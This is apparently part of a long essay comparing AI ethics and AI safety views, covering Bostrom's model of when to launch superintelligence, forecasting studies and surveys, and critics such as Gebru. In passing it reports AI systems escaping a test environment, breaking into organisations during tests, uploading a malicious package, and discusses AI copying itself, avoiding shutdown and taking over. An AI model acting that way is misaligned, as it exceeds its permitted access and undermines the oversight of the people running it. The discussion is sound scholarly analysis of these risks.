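Even if only living people count, their loss of self-government can count as well as their deaths. Suppose living without any say in government makes each year a tenth worse. A person with 40 years left then loses the equivalent of four years of life, a tenth of what they would lose by dying.

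If only living people count, an AI takeover that ended after a century would be rated almost the same as one that lasted forever, because hardly anyone alive today would live to see it end. Whether the takeover is permanent would therefore matter very little. If the AIs also cured most diseases, living people might gain more in health than they lost in freedom. The takeover would then count as a net benefit, even though their descendants would never have had a choice about it.

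For this reason, some effective altruists argue that extinction is the only existential risk that can be a priority without longtermism, and that concern about the others depends on valuing humanity's long-term potential. Others reply that caring about children, grandchildren and perhaps great-grandchildren is enough to justify most of the work people now do in the name of the long term.

Shulman and Thornley would include that concern in cost-benefit analysis by counting what citizens would pay for the sake of others. They have in mind refuges that would help survivors rebuild civilisation but do little for most people now alive. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. The same method could put a price on preventing a permanent loss of control, but that price would depend on how much living people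 cared about their descendants. If they didn't care at all, it would reflect only the benefits they expected within their own lifetimes.

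## Why concern for living people can also favour building AI sooner

Anyone who counts only living people must also count the people whom AI might save. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a sufficiently advanced AI might find cures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk of extinction. He concludes that if only existing people matter, even a high risk is often worth taking. This conclusion, from the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", is awkward for anyone who presents AI safety as a way to protect the living.

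Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view to see what follows from it, without endorsing it, and leaves the impersonal view for later work. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but will die of the disease without it. He prefers this to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, which suggests that people would be safe if they didn't play. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will die even if it is never built, most of them within a few decades.

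### Where the 97% figure comes from

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. The average person would have about 40 years left without it, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If superintelligence is launched, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

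If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. That is more than 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. A person with a constant yearly risk m lives 1/m years on average. Launching is therefore worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ and not launching is worth q₀/m₀, so launching is better if

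x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as now, the limit rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it cures some diseases but can't stop ageing, remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years and the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, about 33%. That is still well above the 5% chance the median AI researcher gave to "extremely bad" outcomes in 2023.

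Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where a reader challenged the 97% figure in the comments. Suppose somebody could give 3% of people another 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. Life expectancy would rise slightly, just as it would after a launch with a 97% risk of extinction, but almost everyone would find this monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. It leaves out how the extra years are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth. He also saw a moral difference between killing people in a lottery and allowing a risky technology to go ahead.

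### How long to wait for safer AI

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching, so most of the paper is about delay. In the timing model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. If p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which it declines, a launch after t years gives each person an expected

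E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years of life. The first term is the years lived before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and the years that follow if it does. E(t) is highest when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that threshold is 18.6%. Someone who starts with a 50% risk should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far, and someone who starts with a 5% risk shouldn't wait at all. A year's research removes about five percentage points from a 50% risk, which is more than the 2.5% of people who die before they can benefit, but it removes only half a point from a 5% risk.

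Very slow and very fast progress both shorten the best delay. With a 50% risk and progress of 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is better. With progress of 90% a year, most of the danger is gone after 1.7 years.

Bostrom then adds three complications, one on top of another. The table gives the best delay when safety improves by 10% a year:

| What the model includes | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
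|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Plus life twice as good afterwards | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Plus diminishing value of extra years | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours delay because most of the benefit is centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the simple choice between now and never from 97% to about 44%. Discounting therefore weakens the case for rushing much more than the case for worrying about a catastrophe in the next ten years.

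The better life would be after the launch, the more people lose by waiting. If it is good enough, discounting even starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people want the improvement soon. The last row accounts for caution about risk, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Even with that caution, someone who starts from a 50% risk of killing everyone would launch when the risk was still 21%.

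The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. It treats an average of 40 years left as a death rate of 2.5% a year, which is too high because most people are young and few of them will die soon. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Just over a fifth of the people now alive will die in the next 25 years, or about 1% a year. With a death rate of 1%, the risk at which it is best to launch falls from 18.6% to about 8%, and the best delay for someone who starts from a 20% risk rises from eight months to nearly nine years. Bostrom's argument still holds with this correction, but most of his short delays become much longer.

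### Whose interests favour speed

The best date also differs from person to person. If safety improves by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live would launch once the risk fell to 54%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it was about 13%. Bostrom points out that people who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain. Many governments and philosophers give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, and doing so makes the best date for society as a whole earlier. Although populations in poor countries are younger, he thinks people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

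Bostrom rejects the idea that a person who reaches about 70 has already had a full life. If that were true, the principle would favour delay, because the young would have the most to lose. He thinks years after 70 seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

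That study supports his claim that old people value their lives, but it is a problem for the rest of his argument. If very ill people would trade so little time for perfect health, they have more to lose from a failed launch than he suggests. Their answers also imply that good health alone would improve a year of life by less than a tenth, so most of the doubling in the table would have to come from something else, such as wealth.

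### Fast to capability, slow to deploy

Safety research will probably speed up once superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and perhaps use it to help with the research. Until then, they can study only weaker systems. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of rapid progress that slows once the easiest problems are solved.

In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, for a total reduction of 23%. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, after which progress slows again. The first four months remove about 30% of the remaining risk, more than the previous five years did. The best pause after the system is ready is about nine months if launching today would carry a 20% risk, and 1.3 years if it would carry a 50% risk.

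If people could also speed up development in this scenario, those who start from either risk should skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 80%, people should not speed up, because the slow early progress is too valuable to lose.

The advice to hurry depends heavily on the burst of progress, whose size Bostrom chose for illustration. Bostrom's model also places all the danger at deployment. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests in 2026, and a much more capable system might cause a catastrophe while researchers were still studying it, in which case the pause would be risky too.

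Tests can provide information as well as safety. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails four times in five. Such a test can identify very risky systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the five-year scenario, using it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He recommends a rule for deciding when to launch rather than a fixed date, because a fixed date doesn't take bad results into account. The rule helps only if the people in charge are willing to follow it.

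A real pause could also go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, or development might move to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Bostrom particularly fears that a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive if a leading company uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when they catch up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

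### What the calculation leaves out

The models assume that everyone receives the longer life. One reader objected that perhaps only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and launching would be worthwhile only if the risk of extinction was below about one in 80,000. If a tenth of humanity benefited, the limit would be 77%, but the other nine tenths would run the same risk without benefiting. Other readers feared that whoever controlled superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, an outcome worse than death that the models don't include. Bostrom acknowledges that the country or company that develops it first might gain more than others, but treats that question as outside the paper's scope.

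The medical gains are also an assumption. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60, someone who started from a 20% risk with safety improving by 10% a year should wait about 11 years, even at the model's high death rate. Several readers complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance of longer lives without superintelligence. He agrees that this would matter a great deal. If people knew that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would still be alive. He gave readers no probability, but replied that progress on ageing had been slow and that weaker AI might speed it up, which he considered another reason to place any pause as late as possible.

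Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that real people want things that a count of healthy life years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world they understand, and the survival of humanity. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. In his view, the choice of moral framework already determines the result of the calculation.

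Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the person-affecting view correct on its own, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and deserves separate study. He thinks concern for family has roughly no net effect on when people would want AI built, because parents would wait for their children's sake and children would want it sooner for their parents' sake. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about their existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is true, but it doesn't answer Kulveit or Habryka, because a person can care much less about future generations than about the living and still think it would be terrible if future generations never existed.

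Even a modest concern of that kind would delay the launch. Another reader reran the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety improvements cut it by 10% a year, these people would launch after 11 years instead of eight months. The delay would lower their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%.

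In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises both Bostrom's paper and his judgement. Häggström names Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, and was shocked to see him mostly favour moving quickly. He thinks the focus on living people gives Bostrom a convenient defence, since Bostrom can answer any complaint by saying that the conclusions merely follow from a view he doesn't hold. Häggström thinks a researcher is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first and postponing the other half.

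The complaint is partly fair. Bostrom states his assumption in the subtitle and again near the start, but he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is appropriate only if nobody but the living counts. Failed surgery kills one patient, whereas a failed AI launch would kill everyone and prevent any future generations from existing.

Häggström also raises the question of consent. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent shockingly elitist. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient considering an operation can use an analysis of the risks, whoever makes the final decision. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't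 give anyone permission to act on the result.

### The same probabilities, different speeds

Giving two people identical forecasts isolates their moral disagreement. Both think that safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk from AI each year, and that there is a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The first person counts only people now alive. The second holds an extreme version of the impersonal view, caring only about whether humanity survives, and would wait until the risk from AI had fallen to about 0.9%.

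| Risk of launching today | Only the living count (2.5% die each year) | Only the living count (1% die each year) | Only humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 16 years |
| 10% | No delay | 2 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 9 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years | 38 years |

Better forecasts wouldn't resolve these two people's disagreement, because they already agree on every forecast. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce existential risk, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

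The disagreement matters less when the danger is high. At a 50% risk, both people want a delay of at least nine years, far longer than the time left under the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They could campaign together for a slowdown and might discover their disagreement only after the campaign had succeeded. MacAskill warned about this kind of fragile agreement in 2022.

At a 5% risk of extinction, concern for only the living and concern for future generations too favour different choices today, however soon superintelligence could arrive. Launching now would cause about 415 million expected deaths among the living. Waiting 16 years would reduce the risk to about 0.9%, but around a billion people now alive would die of other causes in the meantime. If superintelligence could have saved most of them, someone who counts only the living should launch, while someone who also counts the generations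 that extinction would prevent has a strong reason to wait.

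## What surveys and structured debates show about the source of the disagreement

We can easily imagine two people who share every forecast about AI and still want different things. Real people who argue about AI seldom share their forecasts, so it is harder to tell whether they disagree over facts or values.

If the dispute were only about probabilities and dates, people who thought catastrophe equally likely and equally soon would give it roughly the same priority whether they belonged to the AI ethics or the AI safety community, and anyone who came to think it more likely would give it higher priority. A proper test would ask people in both communities for their probabilities, priorities and moral views, give them new evidence, and ask again. Nobody seems to have run the full test, though several researchers have done parts of it.

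In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report asking a Harvard audience the same questions before and after Soares's talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment if nobody restrains the companies building it rose from about 50% to about 70%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

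Both figures moved as they would if the dispute were factual, but Kestin and Soares don't report whether the same people changed both answers. Their priority question was also easy to agree with, because it placed AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war and didn't require anyone to rank anything lower. In Coleman and colleagues' experiments, Americans readily endorsed a stronger statement about extinction but ranked extinction below healthcare and poverty when they had to choose.

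### Eight weeks of argument

The most thorough attempt to find the source of the disagreement is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they differ. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of eleven people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They were recommended mostly by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

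For eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median member of the concerned group spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as either extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left people numerous and prosperous would not count.

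| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
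| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the most worried sceptic gave a 2% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, still below the 2.4% from the least worried member of the concerned group. Six people in the concerned group had lowered their estimates. Three of them credited the reaction of governments and the public to AI that spring, shortly after GPT-4's release, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

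The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, or a group like it, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Popular topics such as AI's near-term effect on the economy were not strong cruxes.

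The groups also wanted different evidence, so news that changed one group's views would often not change the other's. Sceptics would learn most from demonstrations of AI seeking power or from the development of new lethal technologies, while the concerned group would learn most from the progress of alignment research.

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement mainly to four expectations: how long AI will take to far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These are factual questions rather than moral ones, but few of them will be clear by 2030.

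The forecasts for the next thousand years come closest to supporting the claim that the dispute is about dates. The two groups almost agreed on whether AI would eventually do terrible harm. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, but the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium, so nearly all the victims in their forecasts would be people not yet born. Sceptics could therefore set most of the risk aside if they considered only people alive today, but might think a 30% chance of disaster within a thousand years extremely important if they also considered later generations.

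The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that people who predict a break with history have to argue this way because they have no precedent to cite. Another reader replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. People who weigh arguments so differently could study the same facts and still give different probabilities.

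The study's organisers chose participants for their probability estimates, so it was bound to find a disagreement about probabilities, and more hours of debate could not have fixed this limitation. The sceptics were also mostly superforecasters, whose doubts may have little to do with what divides AI safety from AI ethics.

The forecasts also don't show how anyone ranked AI against other problems. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy, since both were far too high. That person might have supported the same policies as the concerned group despite disagreeing with them about the odds.

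### What events have settled since

Most of the study's questions will resolve in 2030, but some questions from the 2022 tournament, from which the study drew its sceptics, already have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

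People who expected fast progress have therefore been more accurate about it so far, but that does not show that their fears are justified. Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk.

The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. The break-ins Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are demonstrations of a kind, but they don't settle the crux about METR, which was about an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.

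### Whether sceptics just haven't heard the arguments

Some people in AI safety suspect that sceptics have never properly encountered their case. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 111 replied, about one in ten. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

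Many respondents knew little of the safety literature. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. Familiarity with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, went with a larger difference in whether respondents thought people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Of those familiar with the problem, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest.

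Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The causation could run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, ranging from a warning by Stuart Russell to an ordinary news article, and the passages barely changed respondents' opinions.

The adversarial collaboration was a much stronger test of the arguments than a passage that takes less than five minutes to read. After a median of 80 hours, its sceptics could summarise the concerned group's arguments well but had hardly changed their estimates. At the Harvard talk, nine of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The arguments seem to persuade newcomers much more than people who already know them. Explaining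 the case again to AI ethics critics who have written about AI safety for years is therefore unlikely to end the dispute.

Timelines matter to some doubters. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and those people tended to be sceptical about the danger in other ways. This fits Seth Herd's impression that some doubts about risk are really doubts about timelines. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth of the respondents must therefore have thought the danger both exaggerated and worth attention, as the sceptic in the adversarial collaboration did.

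### What people argue about in public

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied disagreements among guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. They then used the models to compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and identify the root differences, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

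In the debate over existential risk, 40% of root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

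This looks like good evidence that the dispute is factual, and Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support. But their own study compared optimists with pessimists, not AI ethics with AI safety, and took one topic at a time. A guest arguing about whether AI could kill everyone has no particular reason to say whether preventing that should come before fixing a biased welfare system. Speakers also left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them.

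Values accounted for a larger share of the differences, about a third, when the subject was AI companionship. One guest pointed to evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness. Another did not dispute the evidence but thought a real human relationship was better. The sample for that debate was small, and the larger share could be due to chance. Even so, what holds for extinction may not hold for every harm from AI, and nobody has run the same analysis on discrimination or surveillance.

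### Asking researchers on both sides

AI ethics and AI safety researchers have answered the same questions in very few surveys. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) come close to such a survey in *Studying People to Study AI*. They surveyed 93 researchers, recruited mainly through a conference that both communities attend, and interviewed 17 of them. They grouped people by type of work instead of by community: 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative (work on values and principles).

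The questions were about research methods, not moral views. Researchers of all types agreed that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people, but they disagreed about which methods produce good evidence. Technical researchers tended to place less value on interviews, experiments and other studies of people, and to work across disciplines less often. Such differences could prolong a factual dispute, because a researcher who trusts tests of models and one who trusts interviews with the people a system has harmed will each find the other's evidence weak.

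Evidence about moral views comes mostly from the AI safety side. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. It also surveyed effective altruists, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes them as seemingly lukewarm about longtermism, based mainly on whether they thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was good and whether those causes should be its main focus. If that is typical, critics who treat AI safety as longtermism in practice exaggerate the moral differences between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. But someone can think extinction uniquely terrible without wanting a whole movement to concentrate on it, and most of Schubert and colleagues' small sample might have held both views.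 We also can't tell from a survey of effective altruists how AI ethics researchers would answer.

Roytburg and Miller (*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 2025) collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to label each as safety, ethics or mixed. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same community.

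The separation is real but less complete than that figure suggests. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had work matching both sets of keywords. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the two sides depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so the divide doesn't explain most of this concentration. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five links, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels, which is better evidence of distance.

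Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. That may be right, but a moral quarrel or a simple division of labour would produce the same pattern. Surgeons and epidemiologists also seldom write papers together, but few people would infer that they disagree about medicine. According to Bo and colleagues' summary, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify open conflict as only one of four relationships between the communities. The others are ignoring each other, coexisting in separate compartments, and critical attempts to build bridges.

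### More than two camps

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to dividing the debate into two sides, because people disagree about many separate questions. These include whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether releasing models openly is dangerous, and how much control anyone has over where the technology goes. An answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others, and members of each camp disagree among themselves about several of them.

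Bristow and colleagues still think the communities differ on the whole. They call the probability of uncontrollable AI arguably one of the root differences, and trace later arguments about urgency, money and regulation back to it. They also think that, regardless of that probability, AI safety leans towards protecting the greatest number of people and AI ethics towards protecting those who are worst off. If they are right, shared forecasts would remove a large part of the dispute but not all of it. However, their view is based on reading what the two communities write, and nobody has measured how much of the dispute each difference explains.

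The objection also affects how to interpret the probabilities people give. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think the most likely reason is that such a change among trusted people would signal important new evidence, but loyalty could also lead people to follow their peers. If people partly choose their probability to match their group, a strong link between probabilities and priorities would not show that the probabilities came first.

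One respondent to Field's survey wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". That complaint would fit both Timnit Gebru, who dismisses talk of AI going rogue, and Jacob Coxon, who warns of extinction.

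## Which moral and political differences remain when the probabilities are agreed

Few people in AI ethics or AI safety change their forecasts enough to show whether their priorities would change too. But we can imagine an ethics scholar and a safety researcher swapping forecasts, and ask which of their other convictions would also change.

### Two people change their forecasts

The scholar studies welfare software that wrongly stops payments to minority families. She has always dismissed talk of extinction, but new evidence persuades her that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years.

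She could no longer call the danger imaginary or treat the companies' warnings as mere advertising. She would also have to accept that the families she studies have a one-in-ten chance of dying because of AI, and that this is a greater threat to them than the software. She would probably support emergency measures she used to find absurd.

She would still think that officials wrong these families, because that belief never depended on a forecast. She would still think companies are responsible for what they build and that the public should have a say in it. If anything, she would hold these views more strongly, since a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone is much worse to impose on people than faulty software. Her views might end up close to those of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic over the gamble he thought it was taking, and further than before from those of safety researchers who stay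 at such companies.

The safety researcher, who studies how to stop AI systems from deceiving their makers, becomes convinced that advanced AI is a century away. He stops fearing for his own life, loses interest in emergency measures, and doubts that experiments on today's models will reveal much about systems built in the 2120s. If he cares only about people now alive, he has little reason to keep working to prevent an AI catastrophe, because almost none of them will live to see it. If he is a longtermist, he may carry on, as some early advocates of AI safety did when they thought the danger might be centuries off.

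Even if the researcher changes careers, he probably won't join the scholar. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a paper on the arguments for AI catastrophe, notes that doubts about such speculative threats may make other causes more attractive, such as poverty, global health and climate change. If he still ranks causes by lives saved per dollar after his forecast changes, he would probably choose malaria nets over correcting welfare software.

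The example shows only that someone could consistently hold these combinations of views. Whether real critics of AI safety hold them depends on what they object to.

### Claims about evidence and claims about blame

Some of their objections are about probability. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, which calls the evidence for catastrophe "thin" and even "nonexistent". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes her as doubting that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Her doubt is about the risk if such a system is built, so a much shorter timeline would not refute it. Bender,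 Hanna and Mitchell would have to withdraw these objections if they accepted the scholar's 10%.

Timnit Gebru makes claims of this kind too. In the podcast interview *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she describes having to tell journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". But most of what she said in interviews that autumn was about blame and power.

In October, the Chinese news site The Paper asked Timnit Gebru about the AI agent that had left OpenAI's test environment and reached Hugging Face (澎湃新闻, *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁*, 2026). She replied that OpenAI had trained its models to exploit software weaknesses, then tested them without isolating them properly, and that the models did what their training had prepared them to do. She thinks talk of a powerful AI escaping hides a basic security failure and helps the company avoid blame. Fortune (2023) had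 quoted her making a similar argument, that such talk "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool".

Gebru's comparison with a bridge, which Moskovitz quotes, makes the same point. When a bridge collapses, investigators look at its design, materials and inspections rather than asking why it decided to fall, and courts can hold its builders and owners liable. Gebru wants people to treat AI companies the same way.

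Comparing an AI system to a bridge works well for responsibility but less well for prediction. Claude Mythos 5 registered an account and uploaded a malicious package to reach its goal, and nothing similar happens when a bridge fails. Engineers who want to prevent the next incident therefore need to study how such systems choose their actions. This need not excuse anyone, just as a dog's owner can still be liable for leaving the gate open even though the dog chose whom to bite.

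If the scholar accepted a 10% chance of extinction, she could still use Gebru's comparison. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of falling would close it, even if the builder said a competitor's bridge was worse.

### Who gains from the warnings

Gebru also argues that AI companies benefit from public fear. Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) summarises her view that technology executives advertise their systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves, so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws". She calls this regulatory capture, meaning an industry's control of its own regulators. When Donald Trump and several executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House on 29 September, she told The Paper that it looked like a performance.

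In another interview with Democracy Now!, the journalist Karen Hao gives an example that supports her. Hao recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators he welcomed regulation, but when they asked about jobs, the environment and copyright, he told them to worry instead about future systems going rogue. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that the 2023 statement on extinction also had signatories from universities, politics and civil society, many of whom don't share the executives' possible financial interests. Coxon's case is another difficulty for the theory because, as the journalist Amrith Ramkumar noted on TPT, an American public television station, someone who has left the company doesn't necessarily have anything to gain from a warning.

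Ramkumar also said that David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. The charge therefore isn't unique to AI ethics, and people can make it for opposite reasons. Gebru wants courts and regulators to restrain the companies, and she objects that the White House agreement leaves them to police themselves.

Whether companies exploit the fear of extinction is a factual question, but the answer doesn't settle how likely extinction is. A chemical company can lobby for weak rules on a poison that really is deadly. If the risk of extinction were 10%, voluntary standards would be even harder to defend.

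Gebru herself describes a way AI could lead to mass death. The Paper's interviewer described American press reports that a military AI system had mistaken an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and that an officer had discovered the mistake just before the navy acted. Gebru answered that if such an error started a war between two countries, everyone's life would be in danger. She blames the "machine god" story for persuading people to use unreliable systems where mistakes can kill.

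Two people could therefore agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about what would cause it. If most of the danger came from armies trusting faulty software, the scholar could keep her present programme almost unchanged and pursue it more urgently. She would have to rethink it much more if the danger came from systems too capable to control.

### Does an ideology produce the forecasts?

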